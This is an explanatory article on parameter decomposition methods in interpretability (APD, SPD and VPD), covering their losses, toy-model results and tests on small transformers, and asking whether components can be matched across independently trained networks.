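# Sparse parameter decomposition, and matching components across neural networks to test for shared building blocks

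## What is a parameter component, and why compare components between networks?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights. The aim is a sparse split, in which any single input needs only a few of the pieces. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, has since applied a later version to a small language model. If the pieces are a network's real working parts, we can ask whether two separately trained networks contain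 the same ones.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights stay fixed after training, while the intermediate lists, called activations, change with every input. A neuron is one entry in such a list. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the 2026 work compares activations to a model's "thoughts" and parameters to its code. The comparison is loose, but it correctly distinguishes activations from the weights that produce them.

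Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, connect their layers through a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the initial encoding of a token (a word or part of a word) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the stream is a vector of 768 numbers. The individual coordinates aren't special, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behavior.

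### One matrix, two pieces

The smallest piece in current decompositions is a rank-one matrix, written as $UV^\top$ for two vectors $U$ and $V$. Given an input $x$, it computes the number $V^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ points along $V$, and outputs that number times $U$. The matrix therefore responds only to the direction $V$, called the read vector, and always writes along $U$, called the write vector.

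Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. Take the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and copies the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

We can remove $Q$ by multiplying it by zero before adding the pieces up, or partly remove it by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, called its mask. On the input $(3,0)$, the full matrix gives $(6,0)$, all of which comes from $P$. The mask on $Q$ makes no difference here because $Q$ acts only on the second entry, which is zero. On $(3,4)$, the full matrix gives $(6,4)$, halving $Q$ gives $(6,2)$, and removing $Q$ gives $(6,0)$.

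Researchers measure this with a piece's causal importance, a predicted value from 0 to 1 for how much the network needs the piece on a given input. At 0, partly or fully removing the piece leaves the network's final output unchanged. Importance therefore also depends on later layers. If the next layer discards the second coordinate, $Q$ is unimportant on $(3,4)$ too.

The same matrix also splits another way:

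$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

These two pieces are also rank-one and add up just as exactly, but on $(3,0)$ they output $(3,1.5)$ and $(3,-1.5)$, so both are needed. If inputs tend to lie along one axis at a time, $P$ and $Q$ are the sparser split. If inputs look like $(3,3)$ and $(3,-3)$, the slanted split is sparser, because $P$ and $Q$ are both needed every time. So the weights alone don't determine which pieces are the parts, though the weights and the data together might, and anyone comparing the parts of two networks has to consider both.

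### More functions than dimensions

Two pieces may not be enough to describe a two-by-two matrix. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to pass five features through a layer two numbers wide. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon in the plane.

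Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. A ReLU can filter out small amounts of this interference if few features are active at once. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features with little interference. This arrangement is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed that their toy networks could calculate absolute values in superposition as well as store features, but said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, in which features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can still recover each one to a specified accuracy.

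A weight matrix may therefore carry out more separate operations than it has rows or columns. The singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, yields at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, so it cannot list all of these operations. Parameter decomposition does not have this limit. On the five-feature toy network, Braun and colleagues recovered one component for each feature, up to a small error.

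### Why divide the weights at all?

Neurons are visible parts of a network, but they are poor units to study because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that can't be considered separately. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation could also cause them, because even perpendicular features look jumbled if their directions do not line up with the neurons. Attention heads, the parallel units with which a transformer moves information between positions in a text, have a similar problem, since the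 pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in attention layers typically span several heads.

So interpretability researchers turned to directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines a transcoder as a wider layer, with few units active at a time, that approximates one of the network's MLP layers (its layers of neurons). These tools have taught the field a good deal about what networks represent, but Bushnaq and colleagues object that they have a different mathematical form from the layers they replace. This makes it hard to trace what they find back to the weights that do the computing, or to use it to edit those weights precisely.

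Braun and colleagues also object that dictionaries reconstruct activations with sizeable errors and suffer from feature splitting. A larger dictionary breaks the same material into finer features, and no particular size is the correct one. When a layer applies one linear map to its input, for example, a transcoder can keep improving its training score by adding ever narrower units. The argument is that components cannot multiply this freely if they have to sum to the original weights.

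That argument isn't quite enough, because pieces can sum to the right total in many ways, as the two splits of the small matrix show. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on a stronger requirement, that one can remove unneeded pieces in any combination. Most of these objections come from the people proposing the replacement, but Shi and colleagues offer one from outside that group. They found that on several common evaluations, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones. This is a warning about lenient tests, and it applies to parameter decomposition too.

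All of a network's weights, laid end to end, form one long vector. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components sum to the network's full weight vector. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The storage may involve many neurons in several layers, but on their view a single direction in weight space implements it. Moving the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that use the fact, while deleting the component makes no difference on other inputs.

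Each whole-network vector takes as much memory as the network itself, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses subcomponents instead. A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, like $P$ or $Q$, that forms part of a single weight matrix. A parameter component is usually a group of subcomponents that work together, possibly across several weight matrices.

Which vectors deserve the name of mechanism? Bushnaq and colleagues set four conditions:

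- The pieces sum to the weights of the target network, the network under study. This is parameter faithfulness.
- As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded pieces in any combination leaves the output unchanged. This is mechanistic faithfulness.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. Without this condition one could declare the entire network a single component and stop.

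The words "in any combination" matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one alone shifts the output by 5. Both therefore count as important under mechanistic faithfulness, even though a test that only deleted them together would make them look unimportant.

Researchers hoped that components would be steps in the network's algorithm, whereas dictionary features only describe its input. They also hoped that the same method would work on any architecture, and that, because a component is made of weights, they could delete a stored fact by subtracting a vector. Trained networks may not have such parts, however, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that the approach assumes "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy models.

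### Do the same parts recur?

Researchers were asking whether networks share parts before any of these methods existed. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, noted that networks trained from different random weights often end up performing about equally well. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts, and the accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then examined whether the four had learned the same features, and reported that some features were shared and others were not. Olah and colleagues later proposed more generally that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, where a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their own evidence anecdotal. It is now called the universality hypothesis, and Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues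 (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, state it as the expectation that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits.

Whether components recur across networks affects how much work researchers must repeat, and taking apart even one small network is slow. If the parts recur, findings from one network can be reused in others. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in once and consult for each new model. If the parts do not recur, each network needs studying afresh, so it makes sense to focus on a few important models, though even that work may need repeating if those models keep changing every year. Some findings might also transfer while others do not. Braun and colleagues hoped parameter decomposition would help researchers study several questions, including whether there are universal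 mechanisms that networks learn regardless of architecture.

Whether two networks appear to share an algorithm can depend on the unit of comparison. Earlier work reported that networks trained on the same modular-addition problem learned two unrelated circuits, called the Clock and the Pizza, which looked like a counterexample to universality. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared whole groups of neurons instead of interpreting neurons individually, as others had, and conclude that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm.

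Whether networks count as sharing building blocks can also depend on the standard of proof. Olah and colleagues observe that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be active on many of the same pictures, even though they are importantly different features. They wanted evidence that the same features form in many models, and then that the same structure of weights connects them. Parameter components seem well suited to testing for shared weight structure, because they consist of weights. But the raw weights of two networks can't be compared entry by entry, since reordering a layer's neurons or rotating the residual stream changes the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Any comparison therefore requires a method for extracting components and a procedure for matching them.

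Extracting components adds a second source of randomness. The training seed, which Li and colleagues varied, fixes the random start of the target network's training. The decomposition seed fixes the random pieces that the decomposition run starts from and improves step by step. Two decompositions of one network differ only in the decomposition seed, while components from two separately trained networks differ in both seeds. A failure to match components between networks could therefore mean that the networks work differently, or only that the method produced a different split the second time.

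No published study appears to have matched parameter components between independently trained networks. If a study found a component in each network that mattered on exactly the same sentences, the two could be one mechanism that both networks had learned, or they could be different mechanisms that matter on the same inputs, as in the example of the fur and the dog. When would a matched pair of components be evidence of one shared mechanism?

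## How does stochastic parameter decomposition find components?

A comparison of two networks can match only the components that the extraction method finds. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025. APD had much the same goals but needed more computation and was more fragile, and most of SPD's design is meant to fix APD's faults.

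### The first attempt: APD

APD begins with a set of random vectors $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each as long as the network's full weight vector $\theta^*$. It improves them by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. A formula called a loss scores how bad the current vectors are, and every number in them then moves a little in the direction that lowers the score. APD's faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components:

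$$\sum_i\Big(\theta^*_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

APD also has to estimate which components matter on a given input $x$. Testing every combination of deletions would take far too long, so it gives each component an attribution, a score computed from gradients:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs. The gradient measures how fast that output changes as weight $i$ changes, and multiplying it by the component's entries estimates the effect of deleting the component. APD keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions, runs the network again on those alone, and trains them to reproduce the target network's output. In practice it picks the largest attributions across a batch of inputs, so $k$ is an average per input and need not be a whole number.

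The last loss penalises rank, to keep each component simple. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which are the strengths of the rank-one matrices in its singular value decomposition. Rank changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. APD instead penalises each component's singular values, raised to a power such as 0.9.

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD to fix three faults in this scheme. One was that the memory needed to store whole-network components grows as $N^2$ if the number of components grows with the number of weights $N$.

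APD was also sensitive to its settings, above all to $k$. Braun and colleagues trained one toy network on inputs in which an average of one feature out of 100 was present. With the seemingly natural choice of $k=1$, some batches contained more features than the number of components APD could use, so it packed two features' computations into one component. Raising $k$ to 1.28 mostly avoided this, but it gave APD more components than it needed on most batches, and APD spread some single features over several of them. With a real language model, nobody would know the right $k$ in advance. Minor changes to other settings caused large divergences on a small network that the researchers had built by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, and they described the result they showed as cherry-picked from many runs.

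The attributions were also unreliable because they relied on gradients, which describe the effect of a tiny change to a component and can miss the effect of deleting it. Suppose an attention head puts 99.9% of its weight on one word. Slightly weakening the component responsible barely changes that figure, so the gradient is close to zero, but deleting the component could shift the head's attention elsewhere. APD would then leave out a component that the network needs and train the wrong ones instead.

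### Rank-one pieces and predicted importance

SPD splits each weight matrix $W^l$ separately, where $l$ numbers the matrices, into $C$ rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top$$

For a matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns, each rank-one piece takes 1,050 numbers to store (50 for $U$ and 1,000 for $V$), while the full matrix takes 50,000. The researcher chooses the number of pieces, $C$, which may exceed the matrix's rank. SPD needs no rank penalty because every piece has rank one from the start.

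The faithfulness loss is almost the same as before, now averaged over the network's $N$ weights:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac1N\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{ij}-\sum_{c}U^l_{c,i}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2$$

SPD replaces the attributions with causal importance, which it learns to predict. Each subcomponent has its own tiny neural network $\gamma_c$, which in most of the toy experiments had a single layer of 16 neurons. This tiny network receives one number, the subcomponent's inner activation

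$$h_c(x)=V_c^\top a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations entering the weight matrix. The prediction is

$$g_c(x)=\sigma_H\big(\gamma_c(h_c(x))\big),$$

where $\sigma_H$ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. (In training the cut-offs have a slight slope, because gradient descent would get stuck on a flat one.)

So $g$ is a prediction based on very little information. A later layer may discard what the piece writes, and the tiny network cannot detect this. Bushnaq and colleagues expected larger models to need predictors with access to more of the network.

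### Masks and losses

To test a forecast, SPD weakens the piece by a random amount. It draws a number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r.$$

If $g=0.3$ and $r=0.5$, then $m=0.3+0.7\times0.5=0.65$, and the piece runs at 65% of its strength. Other draws of $r$ give a mask anywhere from 0.3 to 1. So $g=0.3$ is a forecast that removing up to 70% of the piece will do no harm. At $g=1$ the mask is always 1 and the piece stays whole, while at $g=0$ the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.

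With every subcomponent masked in this way, the network has new weights $W'(x,r)$, and its output should still match the original. The stochastic reconstruction loss measures the mismatch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic-recon}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x\mid W'(x,r^{(s)})\big),\,f(x\mid W)\Big)$$

$D$ is some measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the mean squared error, and $S$ is the number of random draws per training step. One draw was enough. Masking every matrix at once makes this loss noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise version that masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others intact, and averages over the $L$ matrices:

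$$\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x\mid W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l}(x,r^{l,(s)}),\dots,W^L\big),\,f(x\mid W)\Big)$$

Both versions compare the network's final outputs, not those of the masked matrix.

These losses alone have a trivial solution. If the tiny networks predicted $g=1$ for every piece on every input, nothing would ever be weakened and the output would be perfect. SPD therefore charges for importance:

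$$\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g^l_c(x)|^p$$

In the toy experiments $p$ was 1 or 2. A value of 2 would be a poor choice for a sparse autoencoder because it would reward splitting. One active direction of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two copies at half strength add only $0.25+0.25$. In SPD, however, cutting an important piece in half doubles the penalty, because the network still needs both halves in full and so both have an importance near 1.

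The total loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic-recon}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{importance}},$$

where the researcher sets the coefficients. In practice $\beta_3$ needs the most care.

### One training step

In this example, the whole network is the earlier matrix that doubles the first coordinate and copies the second. SPD has already found the pieces $P$ and $Q$, one for each coordinate, but its importance forecasts are still poor. For the input $(3,0)$, the correct output is $(6,0)$, which requires $P$ but not $Q$.

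1. The read vectors are $(1,0)$ for $P$ and $(0,1)$ for $Q$, which gives inner activations of 3 and 0.
2. The tiny networks predict, say, $g_P=0.6$ and $g_Q=0.3$.
3. Both random draws happen to be 0.5, so the masks are $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$ for $P$ and 0.65 for $Q$.
4. The masked network outputs $(4.8,0)$. The mean squared error is $1.2^2/2=0.72$.
5. With $p=1$ and $\beta_3=0.003$, a setting from one of the real toy experiments, the importance charge is $0.003\times(0.6+0.3)=0.0027$.
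6. Gradient descent works out how each forecast should move. Raising $g_P$ lowers the error at a rate of 3.6 and adds to the charge at a rate of only 0.003, so $g_P$ goes up. $g_Q$ has no effect on the output at all, which leaves only the charge, so $g_Q$ goes down.

The same step also adjusts $U$ and $V$. A larger $P$ would reduce the error too, but the pieces would no longer add up to the original matrix, so the faithfulness loss would rise. When a later input is $(0,4)$, the network needs $Q$, and training raises $Q$'s forecast for an inner activation of 4. After enough steps, $Q$'s tiny network outputs 0 when the inner activation is 0 and nearly 1 when it is 4.

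If SPD had arrived at the slanted split of the same matrix instead, the network would need both pieces on $(3,0)$, and the penalty would settle near 0.006 instead of 0.003. On data like this, $P$ and $Q$ are the better split only because of that small difference.

### Why the removals are random

The cancelling pair from the previous section, where one piece adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5, shows why SPD makes a separate random draw for each piece. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the pair shifts the output by $5(m_A-m_B)$. If both forecasts were 0 and the pieces shared a single draw, this shift would always be zero and SPD would wrongly discard both. With separate draws and both forecasts still at 0, the average squared error is $25/6$, or about 4.2. Raising only one forecast to 1 increases the error to about 8.3. The error is zero only when both forecasts are 1, so training pushes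 both upwards.

Braun and colleagues considered a more worrying case. Suppose a network can do 50 tasks, and someone trains 50 unrelated specialist networks of the same shape, one per task, and lists their weights as components. Another component is added so that the total exactly equals the real network's weights. Each task then needs only one component, yet the components may have nothing to do with how the original network works. This decomposition would pass a test that deletes all the unused components together. It would normally fail if random fractions of them were left in place, because fractions of 49 irrelevant specialists and one enormous correction would ruin the output. Braun and colleagues knew that unneeded parts should be removable in any combination, but APD used attributions as a proxy for checking this, whereas SPD trains on the random removals directly.

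Two pieces can also be backups for each other, which is the opposite of a cancelling pair. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both breaks the output. They can't both have zero importance, because some draws would then remove nearly all of both. If the two are equally good, the loss doesn't determine which one to call important. A piece's importance is therefore not the same as the damage done by deleting it alone.

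Random draws can also miss masks that make the output fail. Suppose the output fails only when ten unneeded pieces all fall below a tenth of their strength at once. The chance of drawing that combination is one in ten billion, so training would almost never include it. In a later version called VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues added masks chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### Features in superposition

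Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on seven small networks whose working parts they believed they knew. The simplest are networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, which compute

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

The matrix $W$ compresses the features into a narrow layer, $W^\top$ expands them again, and the network is trained to reproduce its input. Bushnaq and colleagues used one network with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10 dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time. Each column of $W$ stores the direction for one feature and is needed only when that feature is present, so the decomposition should find one rank-one piece for each column.

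On the smaller network they gave SPD 20 subcomponents for $W$. Five of them each learned one column and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. To put a number on the match, they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each of the $n$ columns of $W$, it takes the cosine with the same column in the best-matching subcomponent, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_c\ \cos\big(W_{:,j},\,(U_cV_c^\top)_{:,j}\big)$$

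A score of 1 means every column has a piece pointing in exactly the right direction. A second score compares lengths, and a value below 1 means the pieces have shrunk. For the variants with an added identity matrix, explained below, the scores cover only $W$.

| Target network | APD: MMCS | APD: length ratio | SPD: MMCS | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
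| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions in the two basic networks, but its components were 7 to 11% too short. Its rank penalty applies to singular values, so it shrinks the components and conflicts with the requirement that they add up to the original weights. SPD instead penalizes each component's predicted importance. A predicted importance of 0.95 allows up to 5% of a component to be removed, but the component itself can keep its full size.

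A perfect MMCS is weaker evidence than it seems. Every column of a rank-one matrix points along its write vector $U$ or directly against it, so a piece could have nonzero entries in several other columns and still score 1. MMCS also takes the best match for each column, so surplus pieces don't lower the score. Here the plots of the individual pieces provide the missing evidence by showing that each of the five large pieces corresponds to a single column, but nobody could check every plot in a network with thousands of pieces.

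### An added identity matrix

For the next test, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, into the narrow layer. The network becomes $\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,Wx+b)$. The new layer applies a single linear map, which is the case where a transcoder can keep splitting features. A two-dimensional identity matrix has rank 2, so two rank-one pieces are enough to build it, and the network needs both for almost any input.

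SPD found five pieces for $W$ and two for the identity matrix in the small network, and 40 and 10 respectively in the large one. APD failed here. SPD's results directly support the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, though only for one linear layer in a toy model.

However, the network determines only the sum of the two pieces of the identity matrix, so the pieces have no separate meaning. Many different pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity, and if both members of a pair are always necessary, the importance penalty is the same for every pair. A piece-by-piece comparison of two such networks could therefore find no match between identical layers.

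### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues had also trained a network to compute more functions than it has neurons. It receives 100 numbers $x_i$ between $-1$ and 1, each nonzero 1% of the time, and should return $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. Its one layer has 50 neurons, which read from and write to a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. The network shares neurons among functions, and its outputs are only approximate. For an input of 1, it returned about 1.6 instead of 2. A decomposition should recover what the network actually computes, including these errors.

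The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, which carries the stream to the neurons, should split into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD roughly found this split. To test it directly, Braun and colleagues repeatedly deleted half of the components at random. The output barely changed if the component for the current input was kept, but the error was large if it was deleted. Some components also carried part of a second function, so deleting them increased the error whenever that function was in use.

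SPD produced 100 pieces for $W_{\text{in}}$. Each piece used almost exactly the same neurons, with almost the same weights, as the target network used for one function. When a single input was active, only the piece for that input had any importance. The count of 100 is less impressive because the run had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix.

The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which carries the results back to the stream, was harder to judge. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not know beforehand whether it should have 100 mechanisms, one for each function, or a single mechanism that copies all 50 neurons back together. APD had found 100 mechanisms. SPD found a single one, using only 50 of its 100 available pieces and marking many of them as important even when only one input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD had been wrong and attributed the error to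 a poorly chosen $k$.

They also varied $\beta_3$. When it was too low, several pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ were important for the same function. When it was too high, $W_{\text{out}}$ split into about one piece per function, which resembles the answer they had rejected. At the high setting, the importances also fell far below 1 and the reconstruction errors grew. Both signs can be seen without knowing the correct decomposition, so their choice of $\beta_3$ was not arbitrary. But the number of pieces found in $W_{\text{out}}$ still depends on $\beta_3$, so two networks decomposed at different settings could appear to differ when they do not.

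### Functions spread over several layers

The last two toy models spread the same task over more than one layer. One computes 100 functions with two layers of 25 neurons, and the other computes 102 functions with three layers of 17 neurons. Each function uses neurons in every layer, so its mechanism should include a piece of every input matrix.

SPD found the expected components in both networks. The output matrices again behaved as one large block, now spanning all the layers, with rank 50 in the first network and 51 in the second. These runs had 400 and 500 subcomponents available for each matrix, so this time the correct number was not set in advance. APD had made more mistakes on the two-layer network than on the one-layer version, and it struggled beyond two layers.

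In the two-layer network, the pieces made slightly larger contributions than the original weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why. The results for both networks also depended on the random seed, whereas the simple superposition results were consistent across seeds. This seed dependence matters for any comparison between networks because these toy models come closest to the several layers of a real network.

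### How far a known answer goes

The toy results show that SPD can recover mechanisms in superposition, and mechanisms that share neurons or span layers, when such mechanisms exist, but they can't show that larger networks contain any. Braun and colleagues give some theoretical support for assuming that real networks have parts that meet both faithfulness conditions, but they consider this an open empirical question.

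Knowing the mechanisms in advance also helps in ways that will not carry over to models whose mechanisms are unknown. Bushnaq and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing settings that recover whatever mechanisms are already known, but this gives an advantage to toy models whose mechanisms are all known. They also knew which subcomponents belonged together, so they did not need SPD to group them.

Even for a toy model, "known answer" may be too strong. In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan suggested to Sharkey, one of the inventors of both methods, that APD works only if there is a true decomposition for its components to converge on. Sharkey replied that he was undecided. If he designed a network and someone described it with more parts than he had intended, he would think the description worse, but not necessarily false. On that view, the right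 decomposition is the shortest good explanation. Two networks could then share a component in the sense that the same short explanation fits both, which is a weaker claim than that both contain the same object.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing SPD on a larger network in which part of the correct decomposition is known. One could insert an identity matrix into a layer of a language model, where it changes nothing, and check whether SPD recovers it as a single block.

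## How well does parameter decomposition work on language models?

Toy networks take a short list of numbers as input, but language models take text, where the same word can matter in one place and not in another. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. SPD's small predictors process one word at a time, so they would give both the same importance. Christensen and Smith put a small attention layer before the predictors, so each prediction can depend on the surrounding words.

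### Two small tests on transformers

They first tried this on a transformer whose algorithm they could predict. It had two attention layers with one head each, and they trained it on random sequences in which a special token appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the special token's first appearance. An attention head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to determine which positions it reads from, and a value matrix to determine what it copies from them. The task takes two steps. In the first layer, the position after the special token receives information about which token came before it. In the second layer, the final position uses that information to find the position and copy its token.

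SPD recovered both steps. It used one piece in each query and key matrix, one in the first value matrix, and 11 in the second value matrix, which needs more than one direction because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. With only the important pieces switched on, the outputs almost exactly matched the original network's, but the first layer's attention pattern matched less closely. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. (KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is 0 when they are identical.) The mismatch may be harmless, since only one position in the first layer affects the answer, but it shows that a decomposition can match a network's outputs without matching all of its internal steps.

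The second test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and two sentences that it completes correctly: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD marked 96 pieces as active. In the first MLP layer, two of them were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". When Christensen and Smith removed the directions of one athlete's pieces from the original weights, GPT-2 became much less likely to name that athlete's sport, while the other athlete's sport was largely unaffected. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered Tiger Woods. They suggest they may have found where the network "stored" the fact, but they cite earlier work showing that a fact can be edited somewhere the network does not store it.

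Two sentences use very little of GPT-2, so training can reuse the pieces they don't need and may assemble a new circuit that gives the right answers with fewer pieces than the network's own. Such a decomposition would score well without describing anything in GPT-2. To make this less likely, each training step masked a random subset of the layers and left the others unaltered. If a new circuit relies on altered signals from an early layer, it fails whenever that layer runs unaltered. This makes new circuits harder to form, but GPT-2 had no known correct decomposition that could be used to confirm that none had formed.

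### What VPD adds

Bushnaq and colleagues found a related problem when they tried SPD's random removals on whole language models. A deliberate search could find supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random. Their method, VPD (the V comes from "adversarial"), includes this search in training.

A piece with forecast importance $g$ still gets the mask $m=g+(1-g)\,r$. SPD draws every $r$ at random, whereas VPD finds some of them by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent run uphill. Each $r$ moves, within the range from 0 to 1, in whichever direction makes the masked model's output differ more from the original:

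$$\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial-recon}}=\max_{r}\ \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\mid W),\,f(x_b\mid W'(r))\big)$$

$B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $D$ is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. A full search on every batch would take too much compute, so VPD improves one set of $r$ values by three steps per batch and carries it over to the next. VPD also keeps the random draws, because without them training tends to stall early and can later concentrate on the worst removals while neglecting ordinary ones.

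VPD also changes how the pieces add up. In SPD, their sum only approximates each weight matrix. VPD defines a remainder for each matrix,

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U^l_c(V^l_c)^\top,$$

so that the pieces and the remainder together equal the matrix exactly. This would mean little if the remainder did real work, and it could, because it can have any rank. VPD therefore fixes the remainder's importance at 0 on every input, which allows the search to remove any fraction of it, and adds a penalty on its size.

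Another addition deals with pieces that do two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The importance penalty can't correct this. Suppose a piece is fully important at 8 positions in a batch, 4 for each job. It costs 8, and two separate pieces with 4 positions each also cost 8 in total. The new frequency penalty is

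$$\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c\,\log_2(1+s^l_c),\qquad s^l_c=\sum_{b,t}|g^l_{b,t,c}|^p,$$

where $T$ is the number of positions in each text. Leaving aside the factor in front, the combined piece costs $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$ and the two separate pieces cost $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$, so training favours separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues offer an argument from information theory for the logarithm, but they settled on it largely by trial and error.

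With the coefficients that they used, the whole loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial-recon}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic-recon}}+2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}+10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}+10^{7}\,\mathcal L_{\Delta},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\Delta}$ is the average squared entry of the remainders.

The importance predictor is also larger, and is now a single transformer that takes the activations entering every weight matrix, at every position in the text, and predicts all the importances at once. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model it was built for. So although each piece is simple, the rule for when it matters may be complicated.

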